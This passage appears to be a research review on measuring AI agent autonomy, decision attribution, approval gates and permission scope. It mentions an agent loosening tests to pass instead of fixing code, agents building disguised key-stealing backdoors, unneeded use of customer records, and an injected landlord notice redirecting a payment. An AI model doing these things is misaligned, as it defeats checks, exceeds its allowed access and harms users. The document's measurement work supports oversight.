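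A single level can't capture the role of the person in charge of such a system, or of a researcher who runs several separate agents. Suppose a researcher writes code with one agent, answers occasional questions from a second and leaves a third to run experiments overnight. The researcher is a collaborator (Level 2), a consultant (Level 3) and an observer (Level 5) at the same time. The average level is 3.3, which doesn't correspond to any of these roles.

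Feng and colleagues partly address this by allowing an agent to be another agent's user, so each pair can have its own level. A person might collaborate with a lead agent that only observes its 50 subagents. This is more accurate, but it replaces a single level with a diagram, and it still leaves out how much the person's attention is divided. Someone who approves the actions of 20 agents, each of which makes a request every ten minutes, has to answer a request every 30 seconds. They have the same role as someone who approves the actions of one agent, but they can't check each request nearly as well.

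### Rating the work instead of the agent

One way around the problem is to rate tasks by how much of the work people did or directed, regardless of how many agents were involved. The research group Epoch AI took this approach in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Its descriptions are too broad to track the automation of AI research, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of over 60 tasks in six categories. One category covers running things, including watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy.

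Epoch AI's staff then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1: Marginal | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
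| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

These ratings describe what happens in practice, so they are closer to exercised autonomy than Feng and colleagues' levels are. But ratings from 0 to 2 mainly reflect how useful AI is, while ratings from 3 to 5 mainly reflect who is directing the work.

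Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to find better ways to make them. It also chose how finely to divide the work, splitting a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times and going into more detail on tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. The list could also become outdated. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their results, but AI systems might share theirs in other ways.

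### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale much more broadly, to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, which Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index, along with how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its computing power.

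According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks in model research and development from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most detailed kinds of task. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude then assigned a rating from 0 to 5.

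By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from under 1% in February. Under the definition of "leads", a person still supervises and approves the results. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, so roughly two thirds was at "collaborates", where people still make the decisions.

### How much the 26% depends on the method

The most obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude's contribution. The judge was separate from the investigator, but two instances of similar models may well make the same mistakes. The errors could go in either direction. Agents leave detailed records of everything they do, while a researcher who has a decisive idea on a walk may leave none, which would make Claude's part look larger. But the model that labeled tool calls in Anthropic's earlier study sometimes found human involvement where there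 was none. People could rate a random sample of the same tasks, and Anthropic could publish how closely they agreed with Claude, as Cihon and colleagues did for their three raters.

Asking staff isn't clearly better. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's employees provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

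Some useful figures require no rating, such as how researchers divide their time, or how much of a company's research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. If AI takes over research, spending should shift towards computing. But computing's share of the budget also rises when computer chips become more expensive.

The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides up the work. If an index has ten equally weighted kinds of task and Claude leads two of them, the result is 20%. Splitting one of those two into five more detailed kinds raises the result to 43%, because Claude now leads six out of 14, although nobody's work has changed.

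Choosing weights is similarly difficult. If the two kinds of task that Claude leads take up only 5% of employees' time, an index weighted by human time would be 5% instead of 20%. Weighting by human time also tends to hide automation, because a task takes less of people's time once AI leads it. Weighting by the number of tasks could exaggerate automation, because agents make small experiments easier to run and people then run many more of them. No choice of weights is obviously right, so it would help to publish the result under several.

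If Anthropic used the same weights for both months, the choice of weights is unlikely to explain all of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But the rise doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as autonomous, because many tasks may have been just below the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, so that a modest improvement moved them all across. The list of tasks also comes from July, and if Anthropic applied it to February, the comparison leaves out any work that employees had stopped doing by July.

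Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor key measurements, including those Anthropic proposed in September. This would help with the problem of self-assessment, but two honest evaluators could still divide and weight the work differently.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining the company's research. The team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks,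 and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

This finding bears on the index only indirectly, because the speed of progress and the share of work that AI leads are different quantities. Suppose research were a fixed list of tasks, done one after another, and the 26% led by Claude took no time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole list would be finished 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still direct. It probably does, since most of that work is at "collaborates", but the index doesn't measure by how much.

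Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate of 80% on these grounds. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI. If AI doubles effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress doubles only if the computing power for research doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power when its researchers become more productive, and that accounting for this puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50%. Whichever estimate is closer, a higher index wouldn't translate into a predictable increase in speed.

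Outsiders can't easily use METR's work to check the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers.

Self-assessment matters because companies use judgements about automation to decide when they need more safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

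### Which tasks Claude leads

The index would be more informative if it showed how important the tasks were. Claude "leads", a rating of 4, when it tidies up a chart from a one-line request, and it would get the same rating for designing a new training method from an equally short request. A mistake in the chart wastes a few minutes, but a mistake in the training method could waste weeks of computing or affect how the next model behaves.

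METR's assessment suggests that the difference is large at present. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR concluded that AI still could not make major contributions entirely on its own to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with an index that has nothing at Level 5. It would also be consistent with one in which Claude led 60% of the work, if the other 40% contained most of the decisions that shape the model.

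## How can an agent's consequential decisions be counted?

If a few decisions shape most of a project, one way to measure autonomy is to count those decisions and record who made each one. That requires a rule for what counts as a decision. Suppose the tests for auth.ts fail because the program logs users out a minute too early, and a programmer tells the agent to fix the failing tests. The agent could correct the timing in auth.ts or loosen the tests to accept the mistake. Either edit would make the tests pass, and the instruction doesn't clearly rule out either, so the agent has a decision to make. If the programmer had told it to correct the timing and leave the tests alone, the agent would only be following an instruction when it corrected the timing.

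An agent makes a decision when it chooses between real alternatives that its instructions left open. Reading auth.ts hardly qualifies, since every sensible way of doing the job includes it. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that do chemistry. Under its framework, an agent makes a consequential decision when it changes its candidate molecule, plan or stopping point because of new evidence. Running a fixed sequence of tools doesn't count, however many tools the agent uses, and neither does merely repairing a syntax error.

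How consequential a decision is depends on what is at stake, how easily someone can reverse it, how many people it affects and how far it limits later choices. A decision can rank high on one of these and low on another. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but little is at stake in most such emails. A new headline on a popular website reaches millions of people, but the owner can change it back in seconds. A team can always replace its database in principle, but after a year that may mean rewriting most of the program.

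### Who decides in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions used a method called decision attribution. A classifier reads each session's transcript and lists every meaningful decision. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which language to use, which commands to run). It then credits each decision to the user or to Claude. This gives two percentages for each session, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

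For the auth.ts job, a classifier might list three planning decisions. The programmer decided to fix the tests, and decided that the job would be done when they passed. The agent decided to correct the code rather than the tests. The user's share of planning would be two of three, or 67%. The agent also decided how to write the correction, so the user's share of execution would be zero.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is a fair summary of a typical session, but the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions, and some of those were probably choices of approach that mattered more than any execution decision.

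The study averages over sessions, so a session with two decisions counts as much as one with 50. If the user makes both planning decisions in each of nine short sessions, and Claude makes 40 of the 50 in one long session, the user's average share is 92%, even though the user made only 28 of the 68 decisions, or 41%. The study also left out non-interactive sessions, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Claude presumably makes a larger share of the decisions in those, because nobody is there to make them once the work has started.

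Some decisions are shared between the user and the agent. When Claude Code stops itself, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed. If the user picks one, the classifier has to attribute the decision to either the user or Claude, even though Claude chose which options to list. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has separate levels for a computer that offers every option, one that narrows them down, and one that suggests a single option. Labeling each decision as either the user's or Claude's doesn't capture those differences.

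Users also hand over decisions without saying so. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, identifies "vague requesters", who underspecify their tasks and leave the agent to fill in the rest. But the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. This held even in "vibe coding", where users leave the coding to the agent. An agent can therefore write all the code in a session while its user keeps overruling it.

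Decision attribution can also be used to check how well step counts measure autonomy. Claude averaged about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Step counts rise as the agent gets more say, but they only doubled despite a very large change in who decides. That difference is too small to identify who was in charge of a particular session, especially since an expert's detailed prompt also leads to about 12 actions.

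### Scoring single actions for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined consequences more directly. Claude scored each of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores. These are some of the clusters at the extremes:

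| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
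| Checking at intervals that a system is healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters had low risk, while autonomy varied widely. The high-risk, high-autonomy corner of the chart was "sparsely populated but not empty". The backdoor cluster is in that corner, but Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. It also couldn't determine whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

The scores are useful for comparing actions with one another, which is how Anthropic recommends using them, but they can't replace a count of decisions. Routine health checks have one of the highest autonomy scores in the table, yet an agent that performs them has very little to decide. Like the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues imagined, it runs without anyone directing it. Averages can also hide a few dangerous actions inside a harmless cluster, and the rarest uses don't appear at all because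 Anthropic's privacy rules exclude clusters with too few customers.

Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. But a job can involve many calls. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a job with 100 tool calls would have a 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55% chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably lower for most jobs, because irreversible actions are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Anthropic couldn't group the calls into jobs, so its data don't show how many jobs include an irreversible action. Jobs with long runs of file edits also lower the 0.8% figure, because they contribute more calls to the sample.

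Counting conversations gives a different impression. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* described studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. This is compatible with the 0.8%, because a task can be consequential even if every step is reversible. A person who delegates a consequential task may also keep the important decisions.

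### Large decisions take few words

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers suggest that people still make most of the company's high-level decisions. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which starts with deciding what to work on, what to continue and how to allocate resources. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the tokens. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

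However, the token figure is weak evidence for this. An agent could write "stop run A and scale up run B" in about ten tokens, and then 50,000 tokens of code to carry that out. Planning would be 0.02% of its output even if nobody else helped make the plan. OpenAI's direct statement about who sets priorities is more informative than the share of tokens.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much a few decisions can determine. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, over 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents made nearly all the decisions by number, but the people's two decisions set what the agents worked on and what counted as success.

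In the same publication, Anthropic tested whether models could make more of the decisions in research. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so these results don't show that models now have better judgement than researchers. They also measure capability rather than exercised autonomy, because the researchers made the choices in the real sessions.

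### Counting human gates

Counting who made each decision leaves out whether the agent needed permission to act on it. Li and colleagues propose a ratio that includes this:

R = N_gate / N_decision

N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in a piece of work, and N_gate is the number of mandatory human gates, which are points where the work can't ordinarily continue until a person steps in. A lower ratio of gates to decisions means more autonomy. Monitoring, emergency stops, later inspection and limits set at the start don't count as gates if the agent can otherwise carry on.

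AutoLabs, an agent that writes and corrects protocols for laboratory equipment, has this kind of gate because a person must verify each protocol before the equipment runs it. If writing one protocol involved eight consequential decisions, the ratio would be 1/8. If the agent also needed approval for its choice of chemicals and for its conclusions, the ratio would be 3/8.

The ratio makes sense only if the analyst counts only the gates that apply to consequential decisions. In Manual mode, the programmer has to approve three of the five actions in the auth.ts repair. If the only consequential decision was whether to change the code or the tests, dividing the three approvals by that one decision gives a ratio of 3. That would make the agent look extremely dependent on its user, mostly because the product requires approval for test runs.

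Not every checkpoint is clearly a mandatory gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the common designs. Some agents ask before every potentially consequential action, which is clearly a gate. Others act first and present the result for review, which is a gate only if the agent can't continue without that review. Many work without asking until they meet a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Such an agent might have no gates one week and 20 the next, depending on its tasks, so a published ratio should say what work it covers.

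A gate also doesn't guarantee that anybody exercises judgement. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a clearly dangerous command. An agent with a gate before every decision would have a ratio of 1 whether its user studied each request or approved them all without reading them.

### How weighting can reverse the order

Suppose two agents each work on a project with ten decisions. Eight are small, such as what to name a file, and two are large: which database to use and whether to delete old customer records. Agent A makes all eight small decisions and leaves both large ones to its user. Agent B makes two of the small decisions and both large ones.

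| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share by count | 80% | 40% |
| Share if a large decision weighs 20 and a small one 1 | 8/48 = 17% | 42/48 = 88% |

Agent A is twice as autonomous as Agent B by count, but Agent B has about five times Agent A's share when decisions are weighted. This ranking doesn't depend much on the exact weight. If a large decision weighs w times as much as a small one, Agent A's total is 8 and Agent B's is 2 + 2w, so Agent B's total is higher whenever w is more than 3. Most people would probably say that deleting customer records matters more than choosing three file names.

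It is often less clear how much a decision matters, so someone has to choose how to weight it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives each situation in a workflow a weight based on the logarithm of the amount of money recorded for it. A decision goes to a person if the weight is high, the situation is rare in past data, or the next step is hard to predict. The paper then reports the share of decisions left to the agent.

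Because of the logarithm, a million-dollar decision weighs only about twice as much as a thousand-dollar one, so a few enormous decisions can't dominate the total. That may be reasonable for deciding when to call a person, which depends mostly on a threshold. For comparing how much two agents control, it seems to give large decisions too little weight, since a company would hardly regard two mistakes that cost a thousand dollars each as equivalent to one that cost a million. Measuring decisions in dollars also leaves out harms that have no price in the records, such as a breach of a patient's privacy.

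### Autonomy in bits

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that doesn't require a list of decisions at all. It uses information theory, in which the uncertainty of an outcome, called its entropy, is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is already certain has none. The calculation starts by separating a system from its environment and recording the states of both over time. It then has three steps:

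1. Find how uncertain the system's next state is to an observer who knows the history of the environment.
2. Find how uncertain it still is if the observer also knows the system's current state.
3. Subtract the second amount from the first.

In symbols, with S for the system, E for the history of the environment and H for entropy:

A = H(Sₙₑₓₜ | E) − H(Sₙₑₓₜ | Sₙₒw, E)

The result is the part of the system's behaviour that its own state explains and its environment doesn't. Three simple lamps show how this works:

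| Lamp | Uncertainty knowing the environment | Also knowing the lamp's state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a wall switch | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Turns on or off at random every second | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Alternates between on and off, from an unknown start | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first lamp has no autonomy because the switch controls it. The random lamp has none either, which seems right because unpredictability isn't self-direction. The alternating lamp scores a full bit because its current state determines what it does next. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary also titled *Autonomy*, notes that autonomy in this sense is closely related to memory. But nobody would say that a blinking lamp makes decisions, so a high score isn't enough to show that a system does.

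The measure works well only when the system can't influence its environment, but an AI agent constantly influences its own. If an agent writes a plan to a file and reads it an hour later, the file is part of the environment, so the agent seems to be following outside instructions when it is following its own. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and measuring only how well the system's current state predicts its next one. For cases where the system and its environment influence each other, they offer a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the two interact.

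Even that doesn't resolve every case. Consider a lamp that changes state whenever someone presses a button, with a 50% chance of a press at each moment. The lamp's current state and the button together determine its next state, but neither alone helps predict it. The original measure gives this lamp one bit of autonomy, and the version that ignores the environment gives it none. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) discusses the same situation using the logical function XOR and calls it synergistic. Much of people's work with agents is probably like this, since a result often depends on the combination of the request and how the agent handles it.

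In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) computed this and many other measures for small artificial agents that had evolved to navigate a simple space. Albantakis points out that values estimated from observed behaviour depend on the agent's environment, so they aren't properties of the agent itself. A coding agent would pose another problem, since its state includes everything in its working memory. Estimating the probabilities would require simplifying those states a great deal, because otherwise no two sessions would be similar enough.

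*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) nevertheless adapts the idea to AI agents. It scores each agent on how independently it forms beliefs, how far it acts without human approval, how much its objective differs from its supervisor's, and how often it starts unsupervised exchanges with other agents. The main analysis multiplies the scores for belief and action, so an agent that acts entirely without approval (1) but takes all its beliefs from its supervisor (0) has a combined score of 0. Neither this approach nor the 2008 measure accounts for the stakes of a decision. A free choice between two equally likely options contributes one bit, whether it sets the colour of a button or determines if a database is deleted.

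### Where one decision ends and the next begins

A count of decisions, like Anthropic's index of research tasks, depends on how finely the work is divided. Choosing a database could be one decision or several, covering the type, supplier, hosting, layout and backups. If a user makes two planning decisions and the agent makes one, splitting the agent's decision into five cuts the user's share from 67% to 29%. Weighting the decisions helps only if the weights of the five parts add up to the weight of the original decision.

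Research on why agents fail suggests a stricter way to identify the steps that matter. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest one where replacing the action with the ideal one, then rerunning everything after it, would turn the failure into a success. The same test could apply to decisions in general, by counting a choice as consequential if changing it would change the outcome.

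The test can miss mistakes that matter. If an agent gets two settings wrong and either mistake alone would break the program, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so neither step counts as decisive. *FALAT* (2026) looks instead for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which here contains both mistakes. Replays are also expensive, and because language models are partly random, a second run may succeed by luck.

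Researchers often ask a model to judge which step was critical instead of replaying the run, and the answer depends on the rules they give it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the judge to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, so if an agent repeats a flawed strategy, the judge should blame the step that introduced it. Ten edits that follow from one bad idea then count as one decision. This seems closer to what people mean by a decision than counting every edit separately, but researchers would have to adopt the same rule before they could compare their counts.

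Another solution is to record decisions as they happen. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps design decisions in an editable list instead of leaving them buried in the agent's plans. The assistant asks the programmer for decisions and links each one to a specification of how the code should behave. This approach would make decisions much easier to count, but it would also change the result, because a programmer who has to answer more questions makes more of the decisions.

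### Do classifiers agree with people?

Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records and against a stronger model. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code, and the classifiers' labels matched the stronger model's in most sessions. But a record of changed lines can't show who decided to change them. Anthropic says sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

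Evidence from a related task is fairly encouraging. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a model estimate how long the work in coding transcripts would have taken without AI, and compared the results with 34 human estimates. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't rule out a consistent bias, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, but the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones.

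Attributing decisions to the user or the agent may be harder than estimating time, because it depends on what the user had in mind. A user who writes "make it faster" may already have chosen a method and expect the agent to find it, or may have no idea how to do it, and the transcript could look the same in both cases. Researchers could ask a sample of users, straight after their sessions, to mark on the classifier's list which decisions they had made, which they had left to the agent and which they hadn't noticed. Users may misremember, but they can report intentions that the transcript doesn't show.

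### Omissions and choices that look minor

An agent can also make a consequential decision by doing nothing. While repairing auth.ts, it might notice that the program stores passwords without encryption and not mention it. Scoring each tool call would miss that decision, because it involves no tool call. One cluster in Anthropic's study consists of agents that monitor email and alert people to urgent business messages, and its average risk is only 1.7. Such an agent's most serious mistake would probably be failing to report an urgent message.

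Counting every omission would be impossible, because at any moment there are countless things an agent is not doing. A workable rule might count an omission only if the agent had relevant information and a competent person in its place would have acted on it or told someone. For common kinds of work, researchers could write a checklist of steps, such as making a backup before a deletion or reporting a failed test, and use it to check what the agent left out as well as what it did.

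Other decisions look trivial at the time but turn out to matter. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, a task that would normally take two or three days. A classifier reading the session in which someone set that flag would have had little reason to count that choice as a meaningful decision.

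Waiting for the outcome would catch such cases but introduce a different error. If two agents set the same risky flag and only one system crashes, a count based on outcomes would include only one agent's decision, although both made the same choice with the same information. Such a count also comes too late to help anyone decide whether the agent should have asked first. Researchers could instead rate decisions when they are made and rate a sample again some months later. If many choices first rated as minor turned out to matter, the original count would need a wide margin of error.

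## How can the scope of an agent's permissions be measured?

An agent's permission scope is the set of actions it is technically able and allowed to take, and the things it may act on. For example, an agent that can edit every file on a computer has a much wider scope than one that can edit only the files in one folder, even though the action is the same. Much of what an agent could do is on record before it starts, whereas researchers can count its decisions only after it has made them.

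### Granted, used and needed permissions

Suppose the agent that repairs auth.ts also has access to a test server, a production database (the live one, with real customers' records) and its user's email. To fix the tests, it only needs to read and edit files and run the tests. It also looks up some customer records to see what a real login looks like, although an example in the test files would have been enough.

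| Access to | Granted | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read, edit, delete | Read, edit | Read, edit |
| Test server | Run tests, restart | Run tests | Run tests |
| Production database | Read records, change records, create accounts | Read records | – |
| Email | Read, send | – | – |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Three ratios follow from these totals:

- **Share of granted permissions used:** 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.
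- **Share granted but not needed:** 7 ÷ 10 = 70%.
- **Use beyond need:** the agent used one permission it didn't need, out of the four it used, or 25%.

Logs record which permissions an agent used, but not which ones it needed. Counting only unused permissions as excess can therefore underestimate the excess. Here it would give 60% instead of 70%, because the agent looked up customer records when it didn't need to.

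The principle of least privilege is the security engineering ideal that an agent has exactly the permissions it needs. It dates from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes. They wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and that the default should be no access. Coding agents usually start from the opposite default, because they inherit their user's access to files, passwords and the network.

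An agent with no permissions has no excess permissions, but it can't do any work. The ratios should therefore be reported with the share of needed permissions that the agent has, which is three out of three in the example. Granting enough permissions without granting too many is hard. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models had to work out the permissions for a task. They left out some that were needed and granted others that were sensitive or never used.

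### Finding out what a task needs

Whether an agent needs a permission depends on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an add-on that analyses a code repository and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is necessary if the user asked for that, but excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own computer.

One way to measure which permissions a task needs is to remove them one at a time and check whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the rule files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular repository. Attackers can use these files to request extra access. The system lists the permissions a file requests and runs the task with all of them. It then restores the project, removes one permission and runs the task again. If the finished code passes the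 same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. In the evaluation, the system flagged all 314 malicious rule files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Removing one permission at a time can overstate how many permissions an agent doesn't need. If an agent could get an essential password from either a file or an email, it would succeed after losing access to one of them but fail after losing both. A permission may also seem unnecessary only because no test covers the part of the job that requires it. *Permission Denied* (2026) removes permissions in groups instead. It runs the same coding tasks under increasingly tight limits on network access, files and system privileges, and compares success and cost with unrestricted runs.

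### Why a plain count misleads

In Microsoft 365, the permission User.Read lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the suffix "All" extends access from one user to the whole organisation. A plain count treats User.Read and User.Read.All as one permission each, despite this difference in scope.

A better measure weights each permission by what it lets the agent do. The most important factors are whether the permission allows writing as well as reading, whether someone can reverse its effects, whether it covers one account or many, and whether the agent can use it to grant further permissions.

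*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights each unneeded call by its reversibility and reach. The weight is 1 for a reversible read or draft that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible call that touches someone else, 9 for an irreversible call that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible call that touches other people or money. The scale has no category for granting permissions, but the ability to grant one could reasonably be given the weight of the most harmful action the agent could use it to allow.

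On this scale, changing customer records, creating database accounts and sending email would each weigh 27, assuming the database has no backup. Permanently deleting project files would weigh 9, while restarting the shared test server and reading customer records would each weigh 3. The other four permissions would each weigh 1, for a total of 100.

| | By count | By weight |
|---|---|---|
| Granted permissions used | 40% | 6% |
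| Granted but not needed | 70% | 97% |
| Use beyond need | 25% | 50% |

The weights also show which permissions to withdraw first. Withdrawing the three heaviest of the seven unneeded permissions removes 84% of the unneeded weight.

Choosing the exact weights takes judgement, but the choice may not affect the results very much. Sharma and colleagues ranked several security systems for agents by how much unneeded access each left open, then repeated the ranking with other weights. The rank correlation with the original order stayed at 0.78 or higher as long as the weights rose with the harm, and fell to 0.67 when every call counted equally.

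Adding up weights also wrongly treats permissions as independent. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, which neither permission allows by itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) discusses the same problem across a company, where the combined permissions of several agents may allow more than any one agent's permissions do.

### When neither grant is smaller

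Sometimes there is no correct answer to which of two permissions is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of an agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One suitable permission covers 286 operations in ten services, including some that change BigQuery data. Another covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A company that worries about damage would choose the read-only permission, and one that worries about leaks might prefer the first.

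Xu searched Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables for cases like this, in which either of two grants is enough for the task, each allows something the other doesn't, and neither can be reduced and still be enough. Such cases occurred in 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft's main interface and 3.2% of comparable tasks for Google's. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so real agents may meet such cases more or less often. Xu also compared the competing grants by the number of operations, write operations and services they covered, and by administrative power. For 29% of the Google pairs, at least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite order.

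Permissions at the same official level can differ widely in reach. Microsoft rates nearly every permission from 1 to 4, and two that would each let an app create new permission grants are both at Level 4. One reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses through which a program makes requests) and the other reaches 11. Even these counts may understate what the two permissions allow, since an app could use either to grant further access. Reporting a few measures of reach side by side therefore seems better than combining them into one level.

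### The same tool, a different target

A list of tools can also be too coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends applying least privilege to the list of tools, each call, its details, the data it returns, and whatever the agent passes to subagents.

Sharma and colleagues show how much the details of a tool call matter. In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a scheduled rent payment. An attacker has hidden instructions in the notice to redirect a different payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission for that tool allows both.

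Across 97 tasks, a list that allowed only the tools each task needed permitted 36% of the unneeded calls by weight. A list that also limited how the agent could use those tools permitted 0.2%. Claude Code's Auto mode permitted 30%, and four research systems permitted 8–13% in their standard configurations. However, Auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the legitimate calls in a shared subset, while each research system refused at least 5%.

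### How long permissions last

An agent's exposure grows when it keeps permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions that are available but unneeded at each step and adds them up. Suppose a job has three steps: read a file, change a setting and send a message, each needing its own permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two are unneeded at every step, and the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it also loses each permission after the step that needs it, the total is zero.

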